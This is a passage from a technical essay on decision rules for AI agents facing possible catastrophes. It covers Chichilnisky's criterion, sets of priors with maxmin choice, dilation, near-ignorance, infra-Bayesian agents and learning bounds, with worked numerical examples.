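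The axioms require w to lie strictly between 0 and 1 but do not determine it. Suppose w is 0.05. Running the procedure has an expected utility of 0.5, and the payoff is −49 at every failure, however far along the list. So

value = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−49) = −1.975

Declining is worth 0, so the agent declines. It would run the procedure only if w were below about 0.01.

The second term does not depend on how probable the failures are. If engineers made every failure a million times less probable, the value would rise only to about −1.5. Ruling out the first million failures would also leave it at about −1.5, so no finite number of tests would change the agent's decision, as with the even spread.

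Now suppose that only failure 30 does any damage, with a loss of 50,000. Its probability is about 1 in 100 billion, so it adds less than a millionth to the expected loss. The payoff at every later failure is 1, so the limit is also 1, and failure 30 does not affect the second term. The value is almost exactly 1, and the agent runs the procedure. For the agent to decline, the loss from failure 30 would have to be about 113 billion, compared with about 107 billion for an agent that maximises expected utility. The new criterion therefore gives slightly less protection against any single named catastrophe, but it guards against the far end of the list as a whole.

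A designer could get the same results by maximising expected utility with a prior that is only finitely additive. In this prior, 95% of the probability follows the original distribution and the other 5% lies beyond every numbered failure. The total probability of failure is then 0.0595, so the expected utility is again 1 − 50 × 0.0595 = −1.975. The objections to giving up countable additivity, including Dutch books and failures of conglomerability, therefore apply here too.

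The limit may also fail to exist. If only the even-numbered failures cause a loss of 50, the payoffs along the list alternate between 1 and −49. Mathematicians can extend the idea of a limit to such sequences in more than one way. Depending on the extension, the value of running the procedure could be anywhere from about −1.66 to 0.84, so the extension determines the agent's choice. Chichilnisky points out that extending the limit to all bounded sequences requires the axiom of choice. This assumption in set theory allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them, so a programmer couldn't write such an extension down.

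Her practical examples are easier to apply. An electricity company, for instance, might maximise the expected power it delivers while minimising the probability of a blackout. But that probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if there is a blackout and 0 if there isn't. If the company gives the probability a fixed weight, it is still maximising expected utility, with a larger loss for blackouts.

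For finite lists, *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States* (Chichilnisky, 2011) considers a weighted sum of expected utility and the utility of the worst possible outcome. This rule does react to a single named catastrophe. If the list ends at failure 30 and the weights are again 0.95 and 0.05, the loss of 50,000 lowers the value of running the procedure to about −2,499. But the rule is no longer linear, and it ignores the probability of the worst outcome. For a gain of 1, the agent would refuse any risk of losing somewhat more than 20, however small the risk. Someone who could add an invented disaster to the agent's list could therefore control its choices as easily as in Pascal's mugging.

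### Experiments on forty years and one pill in a billion

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, tested whether people abandon expected utility when a catastrophe is possible. They asked 50 students to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a room with nothing to do. The students first compared lotteries over detentions of different lengths, which showed how bad they considered each length and how they treated probabilities. The researchers then introduced a 40-year detention. Each student considered a lottery between 40 years and three months, and named the probability of 40 years that would make the lottery exactly as bad as a guaranteed detention of intermediate length.

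If a detention's badness is proportional to its length, someone comparing this lottery with nine months for certain should answer about 1.3%, because the extra six months are about 1.3% of the extra 477. The researchers excluded eight students who had answered the earlier steps inconsistently. They classified 20 of the other 42 as consistent with expected utility or a standard generalisation of it. Another nine gave probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, below the predicted range of 0.7% to 2.1%. Ten answered zero, and three gave answers of 40% or 50%, which the researchers attributed to confusion. One student wrote of being "completely terrified" by the last question.

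The predictions depend on the doubtful assumption that how bad a detention is stays proportional to its length, even at 40 years. Most students treated short detentions this way, but losing most of one's adult life may be far more than 80 times as bad as losing six months. If it were 20 times as bad as the proportional rule implies, the expected-utility prediction would fall from 1.3% to about 0.06%. That could explain many of the low answers, but not the zeros, unless those students were rounding or refusing the trade on principle. Chanel and Chichilnisky call the experiment a very preliminary attempt.

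In their other experiment, in 1998, they emailed members of a research centre in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive €152,450. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 refused. By the usual calculation, each person who refused valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. Most were familiar with statistics, so the researchers doubted that they had misunderstood the probability.

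In 2009 the researchers repeated the question, and 77 of 120 people refused. Of the 57 who answered both times, 12 switched from accepting to refusing and three from refusing to accepting. Nine of these 15 had a child between the two surveys. One person who now accepted explained that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards.

The offer was hypothetical, and some people may have refused it because it seemed sinister or because they don't think of their lives as something to trade. The comment about everyday risks also suggests that people who refused might change their minds after thinking it over. The experiments are better evidence of how people react to frightening choices than of how a designer should make an agent choose.

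The two experiments also give only limited support to Chichilnisky's criterion. She and Chanel point out that it can fit every answer in the kidnapping experiment, but they do this by letting the weight of the second term vary from person to person. Both experiments also involve one named catastrophe with a definite probability. If that catastrophe were one item on a numbered list, the second term would give it no weight, just as it gives none to failure 30. The criterion can explain the refusals if the states form a continuous range and the catastrophe covers the part of that range where the second term puts its weight, but neither experiment tests whether people think of the danger that way.

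## Using a set of priors instead of one

No single prior can give each of infinitely many mutually exclusive catastrophes a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0, but an agent can instead hold a set of priors, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each have definite opinions. An event's upper probability is the highest that any prior in the set gives it, and its lower probability is the lowest. People usually adopt such sets because their evidence doesn't support one exact number. For example, nobody can explain why the probability that the planet will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 instead of 0.75001.

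### A floor under every upper probability

Upper probabilities can add up to more than 1, because they may come from different priors. If one prior gives failure 1 a probability of 0.9 and another gives failure 2 a probability of 0.9, both failures have an upper probability of at least 0.9. The proof of result A adds up probabilities within a single prior, so it doesn't limit how many failures can have a high upper probability.

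In the running example, let P be the original prior, with a total probability of failure of 0.01 that halves along the list. Suppose the agent now holds every mixture of the form

0.95 × P + 0.05 × Q

where Q can be any probability distribution at all. Statisticians call this an ε-contaminated class, and *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) describes it as well studied in robust statistics. The upper probability of failure n comes from the Q that is certain of failure n:

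upper probability of failure n = 0.95 × 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ + 0.05

This is above 0.05 for every n, so the agent has a single lower bound that applies to every failure on the infinite list. The failures after the Nth also have a combined upper probability above 0.05, however large N is, so result B doesn't hold for upper probabilities either.

Both results still apply to each prior in the set. Any one prior can give a probability of 0.05 or more to at most 20 mutually exclusive failures, but different priors can give it to different failures. The set must be infinite to give every one of infinitely many such failures an upper probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. With only k priors, at most k/ε failures can reach that floor, since each prior contributes at most 1/ε of them. For example, ten priors and a floor of one in a million cover at most 10 million failures.

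### Choosing by the worst case

With a set of priors, each option has a range of expected utilities instead of one. The best-known rule for choosing comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986). The agent finds each option's lowest expected utility across the priors in the set, then picks the option for which this is highest.

They motivate the rule with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Each of two urns holds 100 balls, all red or black. The first urn has 50 of each, and nobody knows the proportions in the second. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on black or on red. No single prior explains both preferences, because it would have to give black and red each a probability below 1/2 in the second urn. A set of priors can explain them, because it may include one prior under which black is rare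 and another under which red is rare.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that someone's preferences follow the maxmin rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. With the second urn, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The axioms describe a consistent attitude to uncertainty, but the theorem doesn't show that a rational agent must have it.

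For the set of mixtures in the running example, the worst Q is the one that is certain of the option's worst outcome. The rule therefore reduces to a simple formula:

worst-case value = 0.95 × expected utility under P + 0.05 × worst payoff

Running the procedure has an expected utility of 0.5 under P and a worst payoff of −49, so its worst-case value is 0.475 − 2.45 = −1.975. Declining is worth 0, so the agent declines. It would run the procedure only if the share of Q were below about 1%.

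The maxmin rule has the same formula as Chichilnisky's rule for finite lists, which combines expected utility with the worst possible outcome. It is therefore also sensitive to a single named catastrophe, however far down an infinite list that catastrophe is.

A set of priors provides the uniform caution that no single prior could, but it leaves the agent just as easy to control with invented disasters. If the losses grow without limit, the worst-case value of running the procedure is minus infinity, even when they grow so slowly that the expected loss under P is only 0.03. The agent therefore needs a ceiling on losses.

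The agent must also consider related choices together. The encyclopedia entry discusses two bets on a coin of unknown bias, an example made well known by the philosopher Adam Elga. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. If the set allows any probability of heads, each bet has a worst-case value of −10, so an agent that judges them separately refuses both, even though taking both always wins 5. An agent that knows both offers are coming can avoid this mistake by comparing plans that cover both bets.

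### When declining is also dangerous

Suppose the engineers now point out that declining might also lead to a loss of 50. The original prior P gives this practically no probability, but some Q is certain of it. The worst-case value of declining falls to

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5

This is lower than −1.975, so the agent runs the procedure. The choice changed because somebody added a possible danger to the list, even though nobody has learned that the procedure is safer. Any danger of inaction with a loss above 39.5 would have had the same effect.

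The maxmin rule always leaves the agent something to do, unlike a ban on every option that might cause a catastrophe. But when all the options have the same worst payoff, the 5% term is the same for each, and the agent follows P. The extra caution affects the choice only when the options' worst listed outcomes differ. A developer who lists everything that could go wrong with acting but nothing that could go wrong with waiting has largely decided in advance that the agent will wait. Someone judging such an agent should therefore ask how the developer compiled the list for each option, including doing nothing.

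### Rules that may leave several options open

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the maxmin rule with its main alternatives. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the agent has six options.

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
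| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

The maxmin rule picks option 5, which has the highest minimum. Its optimistic counterpart, maximax, picks option 2, which has the highest maximum. The other rules only discard options:

- Interval dominance discards an option if its highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. Only option 4 goes.
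- Maximality discards an option if some other option is better under every prior in the set. This removes option 6 as well, because option 1 always beats it.
- E-admissibility keeps only the options that are best under at least one prior in the set, which are 1, 2 and 3.

So the maxmin rule chooses an option that isn't best under any probability the agent considers possible. Option 3 beats option 5 if the probability of heads is above 35%, and option 2 beats option 5 if it is below about 41%. A supporter of the rule can reply that the agent doesn't know which of these cases it is in, and that only option 5 guarantees 2.35. This reply is reasonable if the agent's designer wants a guarantee.

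In the original version of the running example, where declining is safe, running the procedure has an expected payoff between −1.975 and 0.525. Maximax recommends running it. The three rules that only discard options permit both running and declining, and they still permit both after the engineers include the danger of declining. They avoid the sudden reversal of the maxmin rule, but a program that has to act needs another rule to choose between the two options. A designer could have the program ask a person in such cases.

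### How the upper probability changes with evidence

The standard way to learn with a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each of them. Let H be a hypothesis that predicts a catastrophe, let E be the data so far, and let r be how many times more probable H made the data than P did as a whole:

r = P(E given H) / P(E)

Among all the mixtures, the one that ends up giving H the highest probability is the one that puts its entire 5% on H. Bayes' rule then gives

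upper probability of H given E = (0.95 × P(H) + 0.05) × r / (0.95 + 0.05 × r)

The table shows the result when P(H) is too small to matter.

| r | Upper probability of H after the data |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.095 |
| 32 | 0.63 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 |

The agent can learn that a catastrophe is unlikely if the hypothesis that predicts it fits the data badly. But a hypothesis that predicts an unprecedented catastrophe may fit the data perfectly until the catastrophe happens. In the earlier example of a procedure run every day, one such hypothesis was that the procedure works 1,000 times and fails on run 1,001.

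The hypothesis that the procedure first fails on run 1,001 correctly predicts 1,000 successful runs. The prior in that example, P, gave these data a probability of about 0.5, because half of its weight was on the hypothesis that each run fails with probability 1%. So r is about 2, and after the 1,000 successes the upper probability of failure on the next run has risen from 5% to 9.5%. Under P alone, the probability of that failure is about one in a million. With a loss of 50, the worst-case value of run 1,001 is about −3.8, and the agent stops. The successes raised the agent's upper probability of failure even though they favour the hypothesis of failure on run 1,001 no more than the hypothesis that the procedure never fails.

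Irrelevant data can raise the upper probability much further. Suppose the agent watches ten tosses of a fair coin before deciding about the procedure. P gives each possible sequence of results a probability of 1/1,024. But whichever sequence comes up, some Q gives probability 1 to both that sequence and the procedure then failing, so r is 1,024 and the upper probability of failure rises to 98%.

Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation. The encyclopedia entry gives a well-known example from Roger White. Someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin so that you can't see which side is heads, and toss it. The probability of heads is exactly 1/2 before you see which statement landed face up, and anything from 0 to 1 afterwards, whichever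 statement it is. White objects that if you know beforehand that you will end up with this range, you should already have it. Defenders reply that the two results leave you with different sets of priors, even though the range for heads is the same. This is a fair reply about belief, but it doesn't help an agent that uses the maxmin rule, because its choice depends only on the bottom of the range.

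Suppose failure causes a loss of 10 instead of 50. Before the coin tosses, the worst-case value of running the procedure is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.405, so the agent plans to run it. After ten tosses, the worst-case value is about −8.8, so the agent declines. The agent would give up some value to avoid seeing the results of the tosses, much as an agent that ignores small probabilities would to disconnect a warning light.

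*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to explore other ways of updating. The encyclopedia entry mentions a proposal to drop priors that made the evidence extremely improbable. This wouldn't help here, because the priors that predict disaster also predicted the coin best. The designer could instead allow only Q under which the coin is fair and unrelated to the procedure. The upper probability would then stay near 5%, but someone would have to decide beforehand which events are unrelated to the danger.

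### Why an agent that holds every prior never learns

If the set contains every possible prior, which may seem more honest because any smaller set involves a choice, the maxmin rule considers only the worst possible outcome, as maximin does. The agent also stops learning. Suppose the evidence favours "the procedure is safe" over "the procedure will fail" by a thousand to one. A prior that gave failure a probability of 0.999 now gives it about 0.5, but a prior that gave it 0.999999 now gives it about 0.999. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some prior in the set gives failure that probability after the update, so the range of probabilities is still 0 to 1.

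The statistician Peter Walley showed that this is true for any type and amount of data, as *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains. Walley was not troubled, because he thought such a set represents complete ignorance, which is a rather trivial state. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) gives a similar theorem and adds that Dempster's rule, a different method of updating, can narrow a range of 0 to 1.

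Removing the most extreme priors doesn't solve the problem. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias and a set of priors whose initial probabilities of heads all lie in an interval such as 0.1 to 0.9. However many tosses the agent sees, the range of probabilities still includes the whole initial interval, because the set contains priors that change arbitrarily little in response to evidence. For example, one prior might be equivalent to having already seen 900,000 heads in a million tosses. After a thousand actual tosses with 500 heads, it still gives heads a probability of about 0.9.

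Vallinder concludes that anyone who wants to learn has to choose the initial set partly on subjective grounds. This weakens one of the main arguments for sets of priors, that they avoid arbitrary choices.

### Near-ignorance

Walley proposed a compromise called near-ignorance, and its best-known version is the imprecise Dirichlet model. Each prior in the set behaves as if the agent had already seen s imaginary runs of the procedure, divided in some way between success and the various failures. The number s is the same for every prior, but the set includes every way of dividing them. If a failure has never happened in N real runs, its upper probability comes from the prior that assigns practically all the imaginary runs to it:

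upper probability = s / (N + s)

Before any data, this is 1 for every failure. After 98 successful runs with s = 2, it is 2/100 = 0.02. The value doesn't depend on how finely the engineers divide the failures, and it is the same for one unseen failure as for all of them together. With a loss of 50 and a gain of 1, the agent is willing to run the procedure after 99 successes. The agent can't collect those successes itself, since it would decline the first run, so somebody else has to take that risk.

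The number of runs depends on s. With s = 10, the agent would need 491 successes. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that the usual value, s = 2, makes the model learn too fast about events that have never happened, and recommends a range of values. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends the approach to models without a fixed list of categories. There too, the effect of the initial ignorance disappears as the data grow, and the modeller has to choose a parameter.

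*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains why the model can learn. The agent is completely ignorant about which outcome will happen, but not about the underlying chances, because it considers only one family of priors over them. The model also assumes that runs are independent and have the same chances. This excludes the hypothesis that the procedure works 1,000 times and then fails, so the agent can learn from successes only by ruling out some of the dangers that motivated using a set of priors.

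Piatti and colleagues also found that near-ignorance may prevent the agent from learning at all if it observes outcomes through an imperfect test, even one that very rarely errs. Suppose a sensor occasionally records a failure as a success. A long series of recorded successes could then consist entirely of sensor errors, though this is extremely improbable. However long the series, the set contains some prior that gives so much probability to nearly every run failing that sensor errors remain the more likely explanation. With a perfect sensor, a single success would refute the claim that every run fails. Since practically all real measurements can be wrong, Piatti and colleagues doubt that anyone can use near-ignorance in real statistical problems.

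### Probability that a universal predictor leaves unassigned

An agent with a universal prior may already have something like a set of priors. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them, so the agent's probabilities for its next observation may add up to less than 1. Earlier researchers often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

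On the second interpretation, the agent's beliefs correspond to the set of all distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the predictor does. If the predictor assigns 95% of the probability according to P and leaves 5% unassigned, this set is exactly the set of mixtures in the running example.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility over such beliefs with the Choquet integral. When payoffs are never negative, the integral adds up the predictor's probability of reaching at least each payoff level. The missing probability counts only towards levels that every possible outcome reaches, so it is in effect assigned to the worst outcome. The integral therefore equals the lowest expected utility over the set. In the running example, with the scale shifted to allow for negative payoffs, it again gives −1.975, and the agent declines.

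If the missing 5% is instead a chance of death, and the agent gives death a utility of 0, running the procedure is worth 0.475 and the agent runs it. Ray Solomonoff rescaled the assigned probabilities so that they add up to 1. This makes the procedure worth 0.5, and the agent again runs it.

Treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't always make an agent more careful. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. If ending means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the worst outcome is a reward of 1 each time, since that is the lowest reward in the example. The risky action is then worth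 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They add that interpreting it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that there may be a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. Similarly, an agent may not know how to divide the 5% in the running example, but that alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A designer who chooses that assumption needs a further reason, such as the fact that some losses are permanent.

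### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning agents that use a set of priors and plan for the worst case among them. Its main aim is to drop the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, since the world is far more complicated than any agent inside it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case over a set of hypotheses.

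*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses models that give each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. A model is true if the actual probabilities always stay within its sets, even if they change from round to round or depend on what the agent did earlier. A self-driving car could therefore use a model that is fairly precise about physics but gives only a range of probabilities for how other drivers behave.

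Appel and Kosoy define regret as the gap between the reward that the best action would guarantee under the true model and the reward the agent gets. For tasks made up of T episodes, they prove that some algorithm's total regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Under the new bound, the average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can do as well.

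The bound is good evidence that an agent can learn without an exact model of the world, but it offers less protection against catastrophes. It limits the total reward lost, so a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes could mean that 1,000 of them went as badly as possible. It also assumes that each episode starts afresh, which would not be true after a permanent catastrophe.

Infra-Bayesianism also has its own update rule, which avoids the reversal in the coin-toss example. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary updating discards the payoffs an agent would have received if the evidence had been different. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps them. For each prior, the agent records how probable that prior made the evidence, and adds the expected payoff of its plan in the cases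 the evidence ruled out.

In the version with a loss of 10, the agent plans to run the procedure whatever ten coin tosses show, then sees them. Keeping to this plan has a total worst-case value of 0.4050. Declining after the results it saw, while still counting what the plan would have earned after any others, has a worst-case value of about 0.4042. The agent therefore runs the procedure as planned and has no reason to avoid seeing the tosses.

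Aryal and colleagues also built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a problem with a trap. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the two kinds of world and plans for the worse one. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that start with a probability that the world is risky and always choose the lever with the higher expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

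| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, it has no catastrophes, but its median regret is about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with the rewards the agent gives up.

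In this experiment, the designers told the infra-Bayesian agent that the better lever might be a trap. The results show that the agent can cope with not knowing how probable a listed danger is, but the experiment didn't test it on dangers that nobody listed. The agent also handles only small problems in which its actions don't affect its later situation, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on its regret still grow linearly with the number of rounds.

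## Finite, growing or infinite hypothesis classes for an AI system

An agent can only consider the hypotheses in its hypothesis class, whether it has one prior or a set of priors. Designers can keep this class finite, let it grow, or make it infinite from the start.

Suppose the agent in the running example considers only the first 10,000 failures and gives each a probability of one in a million, so the total is still 0.01. Each of these failures reaches the floor, so the agent takes it seriously from the start. Every later failure has a probability of 0, which no evidence can raise. The halving prior gives failure 10,001 a probability of roughly 10^−3,013. That is too small to affect the agent's first decision, but about 10,000 bits of evidence would bring the failure to even odds.

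### How many examples a learner needs

Learning theory, the mathematical study of machine learning, puts numbers on part of this choice. Suppose a learner sees examples of machine settings, each labelled "safe" or "faulty", and has to find a rule that labels new settings correctly. Each hypothesis is one such rule. Let ε now stand for the highest error rate we will accept on new cases, instead of a probability floor, and let δ be the highest acceptable probability of missing that target. If a finite class H contains |H| rules, including the correct one, a learner that picks any rule that fits all the examples needs this many of them:

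m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give a short proof. A rule with an error rate above ε has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm), of fitting m independent examples. The probability that at least one such rule in a class of |H| rules fits them all is at most |H| × e^(−εm), which is at or below δ when m is at least (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. With ε = δ = 0.01, a class of a million rules needs about 1,843 examples.

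For a countable class, prior weights can replace the count. Suppose the learner picks the rule with the highest weight among those that fit, and the correct rule h has weight w(h). By result A, at most 1/w(h) rules have a weight of w(h) or more, so the learner is in effect searching a finite class of that size:

m ≥ (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) derives a similar bound by dividing δ among the hypotheses in proportion to their weights. With the same ε and δ, a rule of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ needs about 69,775 examples. That is only 38 times as many as a rule of weight one in a million needs, although the weight is about 10²⁹⁵ times smaller. Each halving of the weight adds about 69 examples, so a low prior is a minor handicap for a hypothesis that the data can test.

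An engineer knows beforehand how many examples will be enough for the finite class. For the countable class, the number depends on which rule is correct, and it grows without limit along the list because the weights approach 0. Learning theorists call a class uniformly learnable if one number of examples is enough whichever rule is correct, and nonuniformly learnable if the number may depend on the rule.

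An infinite class can be uniformly learnable. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that this depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The straight lines that divide a plane form an uncountable class with a small VC dimension, so they are uniformly learnable. The class of polynomial curves of every degree is not uniformly learnable, because it can fit any labelling of any number of points, but it has the weaker property of being nonuniformly learnable. According to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Benedek and Itai proved in 1994 that a class has this weaker property exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimensions. If there are infinitely many possible cases, the class of all rules is not such a union, so no learner can have even the weaker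 guarantee for every rule.

Both formulas assume that the class contains the correct rule, that the labels contain no errors, and that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the future cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a bound for when no rule is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

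√((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

To reduce this gap to 0.01 for a rule with a weight of one in a million, the learner needs about 92,100 examples instead of 1,843.

The formulas also assume that the learner can find a rule that fits. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a version for programs of any length. By their formula, about 5,840 examples are enough to learn a rule expressible as a ten-character program. But there are about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters, too many for a learner to try one by one.

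### Traps

These bounds offer little protection when a single mistake can destroy the agent. Suppose a control panel has 1,000 buttons, one of which destroys the agent. The rule "every button is safe" is wrong about only 0.1% of the buttons, so it meets an error target of 1%. But an agent that relies on this rule and presses every button will be destroyed.

A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover, so an agent can't collect examples of traps by falling into them. Cohen and Hutter object that earlier work on robust agents requires approximate knowledge of how the whole environment behaves, which an agent could get only by observing every failure state it is supposed to avoid. They mention a 2019 bound by Vanessa Kosoy that allows for traps, but it requires an expert mentor and a finite set of models that contains the true one.

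Some guarantees don't require the examples to be independent. Suppose a learner labels cases one at a time, following the weighted majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far, and sees the right answer after each case. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The correct rule keeps its weight w(h) throughout, so the learner can make at most log₂(1/w(h)) mistakes. For a million equally weighted rules, that is 19. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) shows that such a limit exists for each rule in a class exactly when the class is a countable union of classes that each have one limit for all their rules. A limit of 19 is excellent for a spam filter but inadequate for an agent near a trap, where a single mistake can be catastrophic.

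Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) discuss an even more general guarantee in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose an agent predicts by taking a weighted average of the predictions of a countable list of hypotheses. A prediction that gave probability p to what then happened has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. On any data, the agent's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

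But nearly all of this extra loss may come from one observation. In the earlier example of a procedure that fails on run 1,001, the hypothesis that predicted the failure had a prior probability of one in two million, so the bound allows an extra loss of about 21 bits. Most of that loss comes from the failure itself, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Five kinds of hypothesis class

| Class | What it leaves out | Main cost | Sign of failure |
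|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and finite | Everything its designer did not include | The agent can never learn of an omitted danger | Even the best hypothesis predicts badly |
| Growing with the data | Hypotheses not yet added | A danger may join the class only after it has done harm | Risk estimates jump when the class grows |
| Limited by computing time | Worlds that take too long to simulate | Poor predictions about other powerful systems | Risk estimates change when the limit doubles |
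| A list plus "none of the above" | Nothing, in name | Nobody can say what the last entry predicts | The decision depends on what someone assumes it predicts |
| All computable worlds | Worlds no computer can simulate | No floor, and no computer can calculate the predictions | Different approximations disagree |

With **a fixed finite class**, as Sterkenburg emphasises, a rule's error rate on the examples is a good guide to its true error rate if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples. The engineers will therefore probably notice if the class contains no good rule. But they won't notice that the class omits a catastrophe if that catastrophe has never affected the examples.

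Making a finite class as large as possible does not solve this. Take the earlier machine with 20 switches, and let the class contain every way of marking its 1,048,576 settings as safe or faulty. If every member has the same weight, an engineer who has tested all the settings but one and found them safe must still assign a probability of 1/2 to the last one being faulty. An equal floor for every possibility therefore prevents learning even when the class is finite. Ebtekar and colleagues use this kind of result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that a learner has to favour some hypotheses before it sees any data.

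Language models now write some finite hypothesis classes. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), a model reads the data and proposes a pool of hypotheses. A program then scores each hypothesis by how short it is and how well it fits the data, and can rescale the scores to add up to 1. Any hypothesis the model doesn't propose gets no probability, so a danger can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

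**A growing class** seems to combine the advantages of finite and infinite ones. In structural risk minimisation, a method that Sterkenburg defends, the learner adds a penalty to each rule's error rate on the examples. The penalty is larger for rules from subclasses that are more complex or have less weight. It shrinks as examples accumulate, so the learner can gradually come to select more complex rules. Someone still has to choose the order of the subclasses, and the theory provides no way to determine which order is best.

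If the hypothesis class grows suitably, the learner's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples increases, but this may take arbitrarily long. Sterkenburg recalls the well-known criticism that, if the possible cases are countable, a program that memorises every example and answers 0 for everything else also meets such a guarantee. If 0 means "safe", this program labels every untested action safe.

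A growing class also needs weights for its new members. If the designer fixes these in advance, the result is a prior over the whole infinite list, and results A and B apply to it. If the designer waits, they can give each new hypothesis a large weight when adding it, but somebody has to think of the hypothesis first. If the agent adds the hypothesis of a failure on run 1,001 only after that run, it can't use the hypothesis to avoid the failure.

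**A limit on computing time** makes it possible to check each hypothesis. Singhal and colleagues give every candidate program a time budget and reject any that doesn't finish. To avoid trying every program, they have a language model propose candidates and keep the one with the fewest errors on examples set aside for testing. This method often finds the exact rule from 200 examples. In a task about prime numbers, the model began with simple rules about digits and eventually proposed a standard test for primes. The results show that a good source of proposals can replace an impossible search through every program. But a program that is wrong about one case in a million will usually pass a test on a few hundred, so the results are less reassuring about rare disasters.

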